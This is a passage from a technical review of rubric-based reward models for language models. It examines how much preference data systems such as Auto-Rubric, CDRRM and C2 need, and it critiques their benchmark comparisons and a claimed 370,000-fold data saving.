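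The first proposed criteria led to the right verdict on 86.1% of the HelpSteer3 pairs. Two rounds of revision raised this to 92.7%, and the last round to 95.8%. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the labels, accuracy rose from 93.9% to 99.2%. The team suggests that GPT-4's labels follow more consistent patterns than human ones. All these percentages come from the same pairs that the criteria were written to explain, so they are weak evidence of accuracy on new prompts. The check filters rubrics for consistency with the labels, and each retry gives a poor rubric another chance to pass by luck. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) describes a similar check for multimodal models, in which a model writes five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair and a verifier tests whether they support the label.

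### Keeping a varied core set

After a few batches the pool of criteria is full of near-duplicates, such as several versions of "be clear". Auto-Rubric converts each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It then looks for a small set R with the highest coding rate:

$$
C(R) = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\,|R|}\,E_R^{\top}E_R\right)
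$$

The columns of $E_R$ are the embeddings of the criteria in R, |R| is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix, and the constant ε controls how much small differences in meaning count. The product $E_R^{\top}E_R$ is a table of how similar each criterion is to every other. The determinant, det, grows with the volume the embeddings span, so the coding rate is high when the criteria differ from one another.

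For example, suppose every embedding has length 1 and ε² is 0.1. A single criterion then has a coding rate of 1.20. Adding an exact copy doesn't change the rate. Adding a close paraphrase, with a similarity of 0.8, raises it to 1.50, and adding an unrelated criterion instead raises it to 1.79.

Searching for the best set would take too long, so the program adds one criterion at a time, choosing the one that raises the coding rate most. After each batch of ten pairs, it combines the new criteria with the current core set and selects again. It stops when the gain stays below 0.002 for two iterations in a row. The HelpSteer3 run stopped after seven batches, so it used 70 pairs. Qwen3-32B then condenses the core set into five general criteria, each with a few tips.

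The coding rate depends only on the wording of the criteria, not on labels or the judge's accuracy. Meeting the stopping rule therefore means that new pairs had stopped adding new kinds of criteria, but more pairs might still have improved accuracy. The procedure never checks whether a criterion derived from one pair gives the right verdict on another. The search for variety may even favour odd criteria, such as a rule about a single video game, because they are unlike anything else in the pool.

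### Five general criteria

The finished rubric has criteria for factual accuracy, adherence to the prompt, clarity, comprehensive detail, and fidelity to the story or context. The team tested each criterion alone, then tested the full rubric with each one removed.

| Criterion | Pairs on which it gives a preference | How often that preference is right | Accuracy lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
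| Factual accuracy | 91.9% | 62.8% | 4.4 points |
| Adherence to the prompt | 85.9% | 59.2% | 3.7 points |
| Clarity and organisation | 97.9% | 65.1% | 7.1 points |
| Comprehensive detail | 97.2% | 65.9% | 4.8 points |
| Fidelity to story and context | 71.9% | 68.2% | 3.7 points |

Each criterion is a weak predictor of preferences by itself, but removing any one of them lowers the rubric's accuracy. The judge stated a preference on the criterion about stories and context for 72% of pairs, which seems high for a matter of tone and character. The responses' general quality probably influenced its answers.

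A person could have written this list without seeing any labels. It overlaps heavily with DeepSeek-GRM's four general criteria, which also include following instructions and giving detail.

The tips in the original version are more peculiar. One concerns the plot of the video game *Undertale*, another is about which early sound cartoon deserves credit as a milestone, and a third is about keeping a character mischievous in a *KikoRiki* story. These are leftovers from individual training pairs. The February 2026 revision replaces them with general checks, such as correcting false premises or covering every part of a request. Yet the tips seem to have helped. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the rubric scored 82.27% on RewardBench 2 with tips and 80.77% without them. Rules about *Undertale* can't apply to many test prompts, so the tips may have worked as examples of how specific a criticism should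 be.

A fixed rubric also leaves more of the weighing to the judge, which must pick the criteria relevant to the prompt and choose the answer that meets the most of them. For the leaf prompt, adherence favours the short answer, comprehensive detail favours the long one, and accuracy is equal, so the verdict could depend on which answer the judge finds clearer. The prompt-specific rubric in the earlier table gave the word limit 40% of the weight, which made the result much less doubtful.

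### Results with different judges

The team gave the rubric to several judges without training any of them. These are their scores on RewardBench 2:

| Judge | No rubric | Learned rubric | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.37% | 80.91% | 6.54 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.30% | 81.66% | 5.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.55% | 82.27% | 6.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.78% | 86.46% | 2.68 |
| GPT-4o | 71.96% | 79.02% | 7.06 |
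| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.80% | 45.36% | 1.56 |

The trained model in the headline comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 78.20%. Qwen3-8B was therefore 3.83 points behind it without a rubric and 2.71 points ahead with one. (The comparison is approximate, because Auto-Rubric's totals appear to count every prompt equally instead of averaging the six domains.)

Gains on the other benchmarks were smaller. For Qwen3-8B, the rubric added 0.57 points on RewardBench, 1.38 on RM-Bench and 2.57 on JudgeBench (nine of its 350 pairs). It lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy on RM-Bench from 87.70% to 83.15%, an exception to the consistent improvement the team describes.

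Most of Qwen3-32B's gain on RewardBench 2 came from safety, which rose by 10.3 points, and factuality, which rose by 8.8. Mathematics and focus barely moved. The Ties domain rose most, by 25.5 points, but it has few prompts. A good judge should score the several correct answers in that domain almost equally, so the team misreads the domain when it presents this rise as proof that rubrics settle close calls.

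Auto-Rubric's scores on RewardBench 2 combine ten judgements per prompt, but voting doesn't explain the gain, because the rubric gave an advantage of 6 to 7 points whether the team used one judgement or 30. With five preference pairs as worked examples in the prompt and no rubric, Qwen3-8B scored 72.57%, lower than with no examples. The other three Qwen3 judges also scored lower with examples. Preference labels may be more useful to a judge when turned into general criteria than when shown as examples, though five examples also carry less information than the 70 pairs behind the rubric.

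The team also repeated the experiment with five random seeds, which guards against a lucky run but can't show whether the rubric would help a different judge. The Llama result suggests that it might not. Llama-3.1-8B is the same size as Qwen3-8B but gained less than a quarter as much, perhaps because an explicit criterion is of little use to a judge that can't tell which answer satisfies it.

The prompt and settings around the judge can matter as much as the rubric. Without any rubric, Qwen3-8B scored 92.93% on RewardBench in Auto-Rubric's tests and 79.7% in CDRRM's ablation. This 13-point difference is larger than any gain in the table above.

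### The claimed 370,000-fold saving

The Auto-Rubric paper claims that its method needs 370,000 times less preference data than a trained reward model, a figure that comes from dividing 26 million by 70. The 26 million are the curated pairs in a 40-million-pair collection that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced along with eight reward models. The ratio would be a fair measure of the saving in data if the 70 pairs were responsible for Auto-Rubric's result and the Skywork model needed all 26 million of its pairs. Auto-Rubric's own comparisons cast doubt on both conditions.

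| System | Preference pairs | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric | 0 | 74.37% |
| Qwen3-8B, hand-written Arena-Hard prompt | 0 | 78.93% |
| Qwen3-8B, Auto-Rubric | 70 | 80.91% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 26 million | 78.20% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 40 million, going by its name | 86.50% |

The Arena-Hard prompt is a set of general judging instructions that people wrote for a benchmark of difficult requests. It uses no preference pairs, yet it beats the Skywork model based on Qwen3-8B, so the method behind the 370,000-fold claim would give it an infinite saving. It improves on the plain judge by 4.56 points, about 70% of Auto-Rubric's 6.54-point gain. Only the remaining 1.98 points, or roughly 37 of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, could be due to the 70 pairs.

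The result also depends on which model Auto-Rubric is compared with. Skywork's Llama-based model beats Qwen3-8B with the learned rubric by 5.59 points, although both have 8 billion parameters. Auto-Rubric matches it only with a 235-billion-parameter judge, which scored 86.46%. A developer who already has a judge that large might still prefer the rubric because it requires no training. But the table doesn't show that 70 preference pairs can replace millions at the same model size.

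*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) had already introduced a simpler way to extract a short list of principles from labelled pairs. In Auto-Rubric's tests with Qwen3-8B, that method averaged 84.45% over four benchmarks, against 84.60% for Auto-Rubric. Auto-Rubric's coding rate and repeated revisions may make the procedure tidier, but a 0.15-point difference is no evidence that they make the judge more accurate.

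The 70 pairs also contain more supervision than 70 preference labels. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues had three to five people independently judge each pair on a scale from "much better" to "much worse" and explain their judgement in one or two sentences. They then kept the three judgements that agreed most and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. Seventy pairs therefore contain at least 210 human judgements, with between 2,100 and 10,500 words of reasons. Qwen3-32B uses these reasons when it proposes criteria, so a developer with only 70 labels would have less information to give it.

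But human reasons may not have been necessary. When the team derived the rubric from UltraFeedback, where the supervision comes from GPT-4 instead of humans, Qwen3-8B scored 80.54% on RewardBench 2, almost the same as with the HelpSteer3 rubric.

The team also used benchmark labels to choose Qwen3-32B as the rubric writer. They compared rubrics from Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, and picked the writer whose rubrics helped other judges most. GPT-4o scored 79.02% with Qwen's rubric and 74.53% with its own. The final scores are somewhat optimistic, because a developer who chose the writer without those results could have seen a much smaller gain.

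### How much 70 labels can establish

A simple calculation shows how little 70 labels can prove about a rubric. It is an illustration, since Auto-Rubric writes its criteria freely, but it makes the problem easier than the real one. Suppose a developer has a list of 60 fixed criteria and wants the best set of five. The number of possible sets is

$$
N = \binom{60}{5} = 5{,}461{,}512
$$

Picking out one set from 5.46 million takes about 22 bits of information. The 70 labels could supply up to 70 bits, but only if they were free of noise and each one ruled out about half of the remaining sets.

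With noisy labels, the developer has to estimate how accurate each set is from its record on a sample of pairs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the measured accuracy on n random pairs is off by more than a margin ε:

$$
P\big(|\text{measured} - \text{true}| \geq \varepsilon\big) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}
$$

For a single rubric chosen in advance, 70 pairs are enough to fix its accuracy to within about 16 points with 95% confidence. If the developer tries all 5.46 million sets and keeps the best, some of them will do well by luck. The union bound allows for this by adding up the chances of error for every set. To keep the total below δ, the developer needs

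$$
n \geq \frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}
$$

With δ = 0.05 and a margin of 5 points, n is about 3,840 pairs. With 70 pairs, the same formula gives a margin of about 37 points. A set that agreed with 80% of the labels might then have a true accuracy as low as 43%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

This bound is pessimistic. Many of the sets share criteria and would give the same verdicts, so their errors vary less than the formula allows for. The developer might also pick a good set without being able to prove it is good. If the labels had no noise and one set reproduced all of them, any set that matched all 70 pairs would be guaranteed to be wrong on at most 23% of new pairs. The 59% to 68% accuracy of Auto-Rubric's individual criteria shows that real preferences are far from that ideal.

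Seventy labels can't reliably separate good criteria from bad ones in a large, arbitrary collection. If a rubric built from so few labels works well, most of the candidate criteria must have been sensible to begin with, and the knowledge behind them must come from the model that wrote them and the judge that applies them.

Auto-Rubric's ablations fit this explanation. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, a core set picked at random from the candidate criteria scored 79.11% on RewardBench 2, more than half the way from no rubric (75.55%) to the complete method (82.27%). Criteria written in one pass, without revision after a failed test, scored 79.84%. Revising without seeing the failed criteria scored 81.98%, so seeing them added only 0.29 points, though it added 2.32 points on RM-Bench.

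### Labels that contradict the judge

If a judge already shares most people's preferences, labels have little to add. They should matter more when the preferences are unusual, and Findeis and colleagues tested this directly. Their algorithm works in five steps:

1. A language model reads each labelled pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
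2. The program groups similar principles, using embeddings.
3. It keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. The model applies each principle to all the training pairs and records whether it gives the right preference, the wrong one, or doesn't apply.
5. The program discards principles that do more harm than good or rarely apply, and keeps those with the best balance of right over wrong.

The result is a short list, usually of five principles. The important difference from Auto-Rubric is step 4, which tests each principle on pairs other than the one it came from.

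The main test used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs that four annotators had each labelled. Findeis and colleagues learned principles from 65 pairs and tested them on another 65, across six random splits. They then repeated the test with every label reversed.

| Judge | Ordinary labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no principles | 72.6% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o, learned principles | 68.5% | 66.4% |
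| GPT-3.5-Turbo, no principles | 64.9% | 35.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, learned principles | 67.4% | 39.5% |
| Small reward model, before training | 64.6% | 35.4% |
| Small reward model, trained on the same pairs | 69.2% | 38.5% |

On ordinary labels, GPT-4o became slightly less accurate with the learned principles. Findeis and colleagues suggest that it applied a few simple rules and ignored subtler considerations it would otherwise have weighed. On reversed labels, the principles raised its agreement with the labels by 39.5 points.

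The last two rows come close to directly comparing written criteria with trained weights. PairRM, a small reward model with 400 million parameters, was trained in the ordinary way on the same pairs and changed its choice on very few of the reversed test pairs, while GPT-4o adapted readily. GPT-3.5-Turbo hardly adapted at all when using principles written by GPT-4o, so the advantage depends on a judge that can follow instructions it would normally reject. Findeis and colleagues also note that PairRM is sensitive to its training settings, and that a reward model trained on much more data might beat their method.

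Even GPT-4o's large gain on reversed labels needed little information from the pairs. Inverting its usual verdicts would have scored 72.3%, more than the learned principles did. The labels mainly had to indicate that the judge should do the opposite of what it normally would, and Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles may push a model into an "opposite persona".

Their artificial preferences are a cleaner case, because the judge could not have guessed them. The team made up 30 pairs in which the better answer favoured cats over dogs, green over blue, or lemon over raspberry ice cream. GPT-3.5-Turbo agreed with 37.8% of the labels without principles and 86.7% with them. The team tested the principles on the same pairs they were learned from, but the principles often matched the real rules. Ten pairs per rule were enough here because each rule was simple and the judge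 understood it once it was stated.

The labels mattered most in steps 4 and 5. When Findeis and colleagues skipped the testing and chose principles at random, agreement fell from 86.7% to 51.7% on the cats-and-colours pairs and from 66.4% to 40.8% on the reversed AlpacaEval pairs. Random selection did far less harm in Auto-Rubric, where the judge would have accepted the criteria anyway.

A judge can also learn unwanted rules from preference labels. In three of the six runs on ordinary AlpacaEval labels, the learned principles included a preference for wordy or redundant answers. The annotators probably never followed this rule on purpose, but it matched enough of their choices to pass the test. Someone who reads the list of principles can at least delete it.

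Findeis and colleagues also tried the reversed test with about five times as much data, using 324 pairs for learning and 324 for testing. GPT-4o agreed with 61% of the labels, compared with 66% after learning from 65 pairs. The extra labels brought no visible improvement, but the decrease may be due to chance, because results from the smaller test varied by several points between runs.

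## How accuracy changes with the amount of preference data

The direct way to find out how much preference data a reward model needs is to train it on sets of different sizes and compare its accuracy after each. If accuracy stops rising beyond a certain size, further pairs add little. The comparison also needs the model's accuracy before training, because if it was already accurate, the pairs may have improved it very little.

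### CDRRM's learning curves

Liu, Yang and colleagues trained versions of CDRRM's rubric generator on 1,000 to 12,000 samples and gave each version's rubrics to an untrained Qwen3-8B judge.

| Samples used to train the generator | Average accuracy on three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No generator and no rubric | 76.4% |
| 1,000 | 85.6% |
| 3,000 | 85.8% |
| 12,000 | 86.0% |

Training on twelve times as many samples raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, which could easily be noise. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained similar models three times each, and the models' average scores across four benchmarks had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points between runs.

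Training on 1,000 samples, the smallest set, already gives 9.2 of the 9.6 points of improvement. The curve has no point between zero and 1,000, so the generator might need 900 samples or only 50. The top row also uses no rubric at all, so a learning curve should start instead from an untrained Qwen3-8B writing rubrics for the same judge. The training samples would account for little of the improvement if that baseline scored 84%, but for most of it if it scored 77%.

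Results from other systems suggest that an untrained generator would do fairly badly. Liu, Xu and colleagues had an untrained Qwen3-8B write rubrics and then judge with them, and it averaged 57.7% over ten tests. Their trained Rubric-RM, built from the same model, averaged 70.1%. But they trained the judge as well as the generator, so the 12.4-point gain isn't all due to better rubrics.

CDRRM's generator reads each training sample once, in batches of 128, so 1,000 samples produce only eight updates to the model's weights, compared with about 94 for 12,000 samples. Eight updates seem far too few to teach a model what people value in an answer. More likely, Qwen3-8B already knew that a summary shouldn't stop mid-sentence, and the training taught it to look for such faults and turn them into a short list of rules.

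Each sample also includes a rubric from Qwen3-235B, and the preference label serves mainly to filter these rubrics. The curve therefore measures how many of Qwen3-235B's rubrics a small model must train on before it can imitate them. An experiment that kept the number of rubrics fixed and varied the share checked against a label could measure the value of the labels.

The filter may also help explain why the curve is so flat. The additional 9,000 samples are more pairs that the teacher already handles well, and none of them would correct its mistakes.

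CDRRM's judge improved as its training set grew from 1,000 to 3,000 samples, then stayed level up to 20,000. Liu, Yang and colleagues argue that this is because explicit rubrics make the judge's task easier to learn. There was also little to gain from training, because the 8-billion-parameter judge scored only 1.2 points higher after training on 3,000 samples than it did untrained with the same generator.

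Papers on other rubric systems often report only the total amount of data, without showing how accuracy changes with it. Liu, Yang and colleagues report 35,600 samples in the OpenRubrics collection. R3, a family of rubric-based reward models that Anugraha and colleagues released in 2025, used between 4,000 and 14,000 examples. These totals show how much data each team chose to use, but a much smaller set might have worked just as well.

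### The same 5,000 pairs with and without rubrics

C2 has no learning curve either, but it tests whether rubrics get more out of a fixed set of labels. It also does without a teacher's rubrics. Kawabata and Sugawara took 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and had the base model write 16 rubrics for each. The same model then judged the pair without a rubric and with each of the 16. They measured its margin in favour of the preferred answer:

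$$
m = \log p(\text{preferred answer}) - \log p(\text{other answer})
$$

Suppose the judge gives the 22-word leaf answer a 40% chance of being the better one. The margin is log(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, so the judge favors the wrong answer. A rubric with the word limit might raise the chance to 80%, for a margin of 1.39, while a rubric about depth might lower it to 20%, for a margin of −1.39. C2 labels a rubric helpful if it produces the right verdict and a higher margin than the judge had without it, and misleading if it produces the wrong verdict and a lower margin. The first rubric is therefore helpful and the second is misleading.

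The generator then learns to prefer the most helpful rubric for each pair over the most misleading one. The judge learns through GRPO to pick the better answer and to classify the rubric it received as helpful or misleading. If it classifies a rubric as misleading when assessing new answers, it judges the answers again without a rubric.

The table compares C2 with a judge trained on the same 5,000 pairs to reason before giving its verdict, but without rubrics. The accuracies are averages over RewardBench, RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 (without Ties) and JudgeBench. Random guessing would score about 38%.

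| Judge | Built on Tulu3-8B-SFT | Built on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.3% | 75.0% |
| Trained on the pairs, no rubrics | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| The same trained judge, with self-written rubrics | 52.8% | 75.6% |
| C2 | 58.3% | 78.5% |
| The same trained judge, with rubrics from Qwen3-32B | 70.4% | 78.4% |

C2 beat training without rubrics by 3.3 points on one base model and 3.8 on the other. It writes more than twice as much text per judgement, so Kawabata and Sugawara also let the plain judge vote 2.5 times as often. On RewardBench, C2 kept a lead of 2 to 3 points with Tulu and about 2 points with Qwen. This is good evidence that rubrics can extract more from the same labels, and that the extra computation doesn't account for all of the gain. (Votes are only one way to spend the extra tokens. A single longer judgement might have used them better.)

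Part of the benefit comes from using each label several times. The 5,000 pairs became 14,806 training examples for Tulu and 14,296 for Qwen, since most pairs appeared once without a rubric, once with a helpful one and once with a misleading one. The plain judge was trained on its data three times and C2 only once, which kept the amount of training similar. Without the misleading rubrics, average accuracy over three of the benchmarks fell by 3.6 points for Tulu and 2.8 for Qwen.

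The experiment covers only one data size, so it doesn't show how many more pairs the plain judge would need to catch up with C2. Qwen3-8B may not catch up with any number of pairs. Training on 5,000 pairs without rubrics barely changed its accuracy, so it is unclear whether another 50,000 from the same source would help.

The choice of base model affected accuracy more than training on the preference pairs did. Untrained Qwen3-8B scored 29.7 points higher than untrained Tulu3-8B-SFT, while C2's full training raised Tulu by 13 points. Rubrics from the larger Qwen3-32B improved the trained Tulu judge by 15.4 points, more than four times the advantage C2 gained from its labels. Some of that improvement probably comes from more than the criteria, because the rubric writer sees both answers, as it does in CDRRM.

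Nor does C2 avoid stronger models entirely. Kawabata and Sugawara describe its supervision as binary preferences alone, but GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's preferences.

### Whether scalar models need so many pairs

Claims that rubrics save data usually compare a small rubric system with a scalar model trained on an enormous dataset. Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on 26 million curated pairs, is the extreme case. But training on 26 million pairs doesn't show that a scalar model needs that many. The two Skywork models in the Auto-Rubric comparison don't isolate the effect of more data either, because they have different base models. The Llama-based model, trained on 40 million pairs, scored 8.3 points higher on RewardBench 2 than the Qwen-based model, trained on 26 million.

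Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, investigated how much more a scalar model can learn when some pairs count for more than others. Their method gives every pair a weight $w_i$ in the usual Bradley-Terry training loss:

$$
L = \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i
$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on pair $i$. A weight of zero removes the pair, and a weight of two makes it count double. The team finds good weights using a small, trusted set of preferences called the target set. As they train the reward model, they repeatedly calculate how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss on the target set, then adjust the weights. A pair gains weight if learning from it helps the model predict the trusted preferences.

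Most of the experiments used a scalar model with only 0.5 billion parameters. The main training set contained about 155,000 human preferences from Arena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena. In one test, the target set consisted of 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and coding. The loss on another 6,796 pairs was 0.6631 with equal weights and 0.5572 with learned weights.

A model that gave every answer a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.693, so this small model had learned very little about technical answers from 155,000 ordinary pairs. The same Arena labels were much more useful when the model learned from them selectively, which raised its typical confidence in the preferred answer (the geometric mean) from 51.5% to 57.3%. These losses can't be converted into accuracy on the benchmarks that rubric papers use.

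The target set is itself expensive preference data, labeled by qualified annotators or by programs that check the answer. Driss and colleagues accounted for this in a separate experiment that compared two uses of the same number of technical pairs, with a base of 33,000 Arena pairs. They either trained the reward model on all the technical pairs or set aside 250 of them to learn the weights and trained on the rest. Setting aside 250 gave the lower test loss for every number of technical pairs they tried. This is a fair comparison, and it shows that scalar models can also improve without more labels.

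Weighting the pairs worked better than discarding some of them. In one comparison, the best selection method reached a loss of 0.619 on the technical pairs, against 0.578 for learned weights. Some methods that selected only a small share of the data kept mostly pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer, which may have taught the model to reward length. Well-chosen data doesn't always mean a small dataset, since the weighted model still used every Arena pair, and someone had to label them all.

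Another experiment tested whether cheap AI labels could replace human ones. With equal weights, a model trained on 45,000 human-labelled pairs did better than one trained on 110,000 pairs labelled by Gemini 3 Flash, and adding the Gemini-labelled pairs to the human-labelled ones made the result worse. With learned weights, the combined set gave the best result. Adding preferences from suspected bots could do similar harm, but weighting undid most of it.

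Driss and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a small trusted set can be so useful. They analyse a simple linear model in which this target set is too small to learn the correct rule from, and about half of a large training set has slightly wrong labels. Training on everything and then fine-tuning on the target set leaves an error that doesn't shrink to zero however large the training set grows, but using the target set to choose which training examples to trust drives the error towards zero. The proof assumes a perfect search over subsets, which no one could run on real data, but the idea resembles the argument for learning a rubric from a few labels.

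The consistency filters in rubric training also select data, which complicates comparisons between rubric systems and scalar models. CDRRM's samples come from a collection that had already been filtered once, and they are then filtered again. If a scalar model trained on unfiltered pairs does worse, the filtering could explain part of the difference. A fairer baseline would be a scalar model trained on exactly the pairs that passed the filters.

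### Building a rubric without human labels

*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) builds a rubric from only a prompt, without preference labels. The program starts with an empty rubric, and a language model proposes one criterion at a time or splits an existing criterion into finer ones. Without labels to check the proposals against, it is hard to decide which ones to keep.

In principle, the better rubric is the one that would produce better answers if a developer trained a policy with it. Training a policy for every candidate would cost far too much, so the team uses a shortcut. Let $\pi$ be the untrained policy, x the prompt and y an answer. If training made the policy satisfy the rubric r completely and otherwise changed it as little as possible, the trained policy would be

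$$
\pi_r(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x,\; y \text{ satisfies } r)
$$

Training would have the same effect as sampling answers from the original policy and keeping only those that satisfy the rubric, so the program can compare answers instead of policies. The equivalence is only approximate because real training rarely achieves full compliance and usually changes other things too.

Suppose the rubric for the leaf prompt already requires the right cause, and the proposed criterion is that the answer must name carotenoids. The program tests it in two ways:

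1. It generates an answer that names carotenoids, then edits the name out. A second model compares the two versions.
2. It generates the best answer it can without naming carotenoids, then edits the name in. The second model compares these versions too.

The first test alone would be too lenient, because cutting the name might leave an awkward gap and the original would win even if the name was unnecessary. In the second test, adding "carotenoids" to "yellow pigments" brings no improvement, so the program rejects the criterion. A proposed criterion has to win both comparisons to enter the rubric. The 30-word limit should win both if the comparing model detects the difference in length.

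Yang and colleagues tested whether comparing answers works better than asking a model which rubric looks better. They took rubrics from three benchmarks and had a language model add a plausible but harmful criterion to each. The comparing model then had to identify the original rubric.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reading rubrics | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, comparing answers | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, reading rubrics | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, comparing answers |
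|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 72% | 84% | 36% | 77% |
| HealthBench | 40% | 91% | 15% | 76% |
| ResearchQA | 38% | 73% | 34% | 65% |

When the models judged the rubrics by reading them, several scores were well below 50%. The models seem to have favoured the rubric with the harmful addition, perhaps because the extra criterion made it look more thorough. Comparing answers avoided most of these mistakes. The test measures only whether the method can reject a bad criterion, which is easier than writing a complete rubric that agrees with people's preferences.

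Removing human labels also requires more computation. If a rubric already has five criteria, testing a sixth on one prompt requires at least four answers, 24 checks (six per answer), and the two comparisons. If an answer fails a check, the program has to generate another answer and check that too.

The comparing model's preferences now replace the missing labels. If it prefers long answers, criteria that encourage length will pass both tests. The method also can't detect user preferences that the comparing model doesn't share. A few labelled pairs were enough to learn Findeis and colleagues' invented preferences, such as lemon ice cream over raspberry, but synthetic comparisons would not reveal them, however many were made.

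### Counting all the supervision

The next table lists what went into six rubric-based systems. The last column matters because the judge brings its earlier training with it.

| System | Preference pairs or examples | Who or what supplied the labels | Text from a teacher or rubric writer | Model that judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | About 237,000 in reinforcement learning | Mixed, including human annotators and checks against known solutions | Judgements from DeepSeek-V2.5 (236 billion parameters) | Gemma 2 (27 billion), trained further |
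| RM-R1, rubric versions | About 64,000 in reinforcement learning; nearly 9,000 with teacher judgements | Mixed; some worse answers contain deliberately inserted bugs | Judgements from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 (sizes undisclosed) | Qwen2.5-Instruct (7 to 32 billion), trained further |
| Rubric-RM (OpenRubrics) | About 35,600 in the collection | People, language models, programs and two reward models | Rubrics from GPT-4.1-Mini, judgements from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite (sizes undisclosed) | Qwen3 (4 or 8 billion), trained further |
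| CDRRM | 3,000 for the generator, 3,000 for the judge | As in OpenRubrics | Rubrics and judgements from Qwen3-235B | Qwen3 (8 or 14 billion), further training optional |
| C2 | 5,000, plus 500 to choose settings | GPT-4 | None | Tulu3-8B-SFT or Qwen3-8B, trained further |
| Auto-Rubric | 70 | At least three people per pair, with written reasons | One rubric from Qwen3-32B | Various models, used without training |

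Ranking these systems by the second column would be misleading. Auto-Rubric has the fewest pairs, but each comes with several human judgements and explanations. C2's 5,000 pairs may contain no human judgements. The figure of 3,000 usually quoted for CDRRM covers only the generator, and the version with a trained judge uses 6,000.

Even the size of a public collection can be hard to determine. Liu, Yang and colleagues list different sources for OpenRubrics than its February 2026 paper does. For example, they include HelpSteer3, while the paper lists the synthetic collection Magpie instead. The collection may have changed between releases, so systems reported to use the same dataset may have trained on different pairs.

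Some labels also come from reward models trained on much larger datasets. OpenRubrics ranked its science and medical answers with two reward models, Athene-RM-8B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M. The second was trained on 40 million preference pairs and outperformed Auto-Rubric's 8-billion-parameter judge. CDRRM draws its 3,000 samples from OpenRubrics, so some of them probably reflect the Skywork model's rankings. A rubric system can therefore appear to need less data than large scalar models while learning partly from their rankings.

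Whether to count those 40 million pairs depends on the question. A developer deciding how much new data to collect can leave them out, because anyone can download the Skywork model. By that standard, CDRRM needed no new human labels. Someone asking whether rubrics make large preference datasets unnecessary has to include the pairs, because the labels might have been worse without them.

The same applies to the judge's and teacher's earlier training. Developers of chat models normally train them on preferences before release, and few publish how many judgements they used. Tulu3-8B-SFT is a partial exception, because it has been through supervised fine-tuning but not the preference training that usually follows. In C2's experiments, it was a much weaker starting point than Qwen3-8B. The two models differ in many other ways, so preference training alone can't explain the gap, but low data requirements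 measured on Qwen3 may not carry over to models with less prior training.

### A fair test of data efficiency

To find out how much preference data rubrics save, a researcher would need learning curves for both kinds of reward model, built from the same base model. Let N(a) be the smallest number of pairs with which a method reaches accuracy a. The saving is then

$$
\text{saving}(a) = \frac{N_{\text{scalar}}(a)}{N_{\text{rubric}}(a)}
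$$

If a scalar model needed 30,000 preference pairs to reach 80% accuracy and a rubric-based model needed 3,000, the saving at 80% would be tenfold. At 85%, the saving might be only twofold, or impossible to calculate if one of the models never reached that accuracy. The 370,000-fold claim for Auto-Rubric comes from dividing the sizes of two finished training sets, which doesn't measure the saving at a given accuracy.

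The training sets should be nested, so that the smallest set's 100 pairs are included in the next set of 300, and so on up to perhaps 100,000. Otherwise, a lucky choice of pairs at one size could look like an effect of quantity. The smallest sets matter most, because CDRRM's accuracy had already levelled off by 1,000 pairs. Each curve also needs a point at zero pairs, where the base model judges with a good general prompt. Pairs that a consistency filter discards should count towards the total, since someone had to label them.

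If Qwen3-235B writes rubrics for the rubric model, it should also label extra pairs for the scalar model, using a similar amount of computation. Otherwise the experiment would measure the value of having a teacher. The computation used for judging is harder to equalise because a scalar model writes no text, but the researcher could match it by averaging several scalar models or using a larger one.

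Of the systems described here, C2 comes closest to this design. It compares results with and without rubrics using the same base models and preference pairs, and one test also matches the amount of text. It has no scalar model and uses only one data size. DeepSeek's experiments include a scalar model built on Gemma 2, which averaged 68.6%, compared with 69.9% for a single judgement from DeepSeek-GRM. This advantage is small, even though DeepSeek-GRM also learned from a 236-billion-parameter teacher. But both models had large training sets, and if rubrics reduce the amount of data needed, the difference should be greatest with only a few hundred pairs.

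The test pairs should include preferences that the base model doesn't already share, such as a particular publisher's house style. On ordinary benchmarks, Qwen3-8B starts so high that both curves might be nearly flat, which would make it hard to measure how much the labels help. With unfamiliar preferences, the base model would start near chance, and any improvement would have to come from the labelled pairs. A rubric should then save a lot of data if the house style can be described in a few sentences, and much less if the editors can recognise it but can't describe it.

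## Benchmark comparisons with other reward models

Most papers on rubric-based reward models compare finished systems on public benchmarks. The scores depend partly on test settings, which can change a score by more than the gains the papers claim.

### ReVeR and its lead on instruction following

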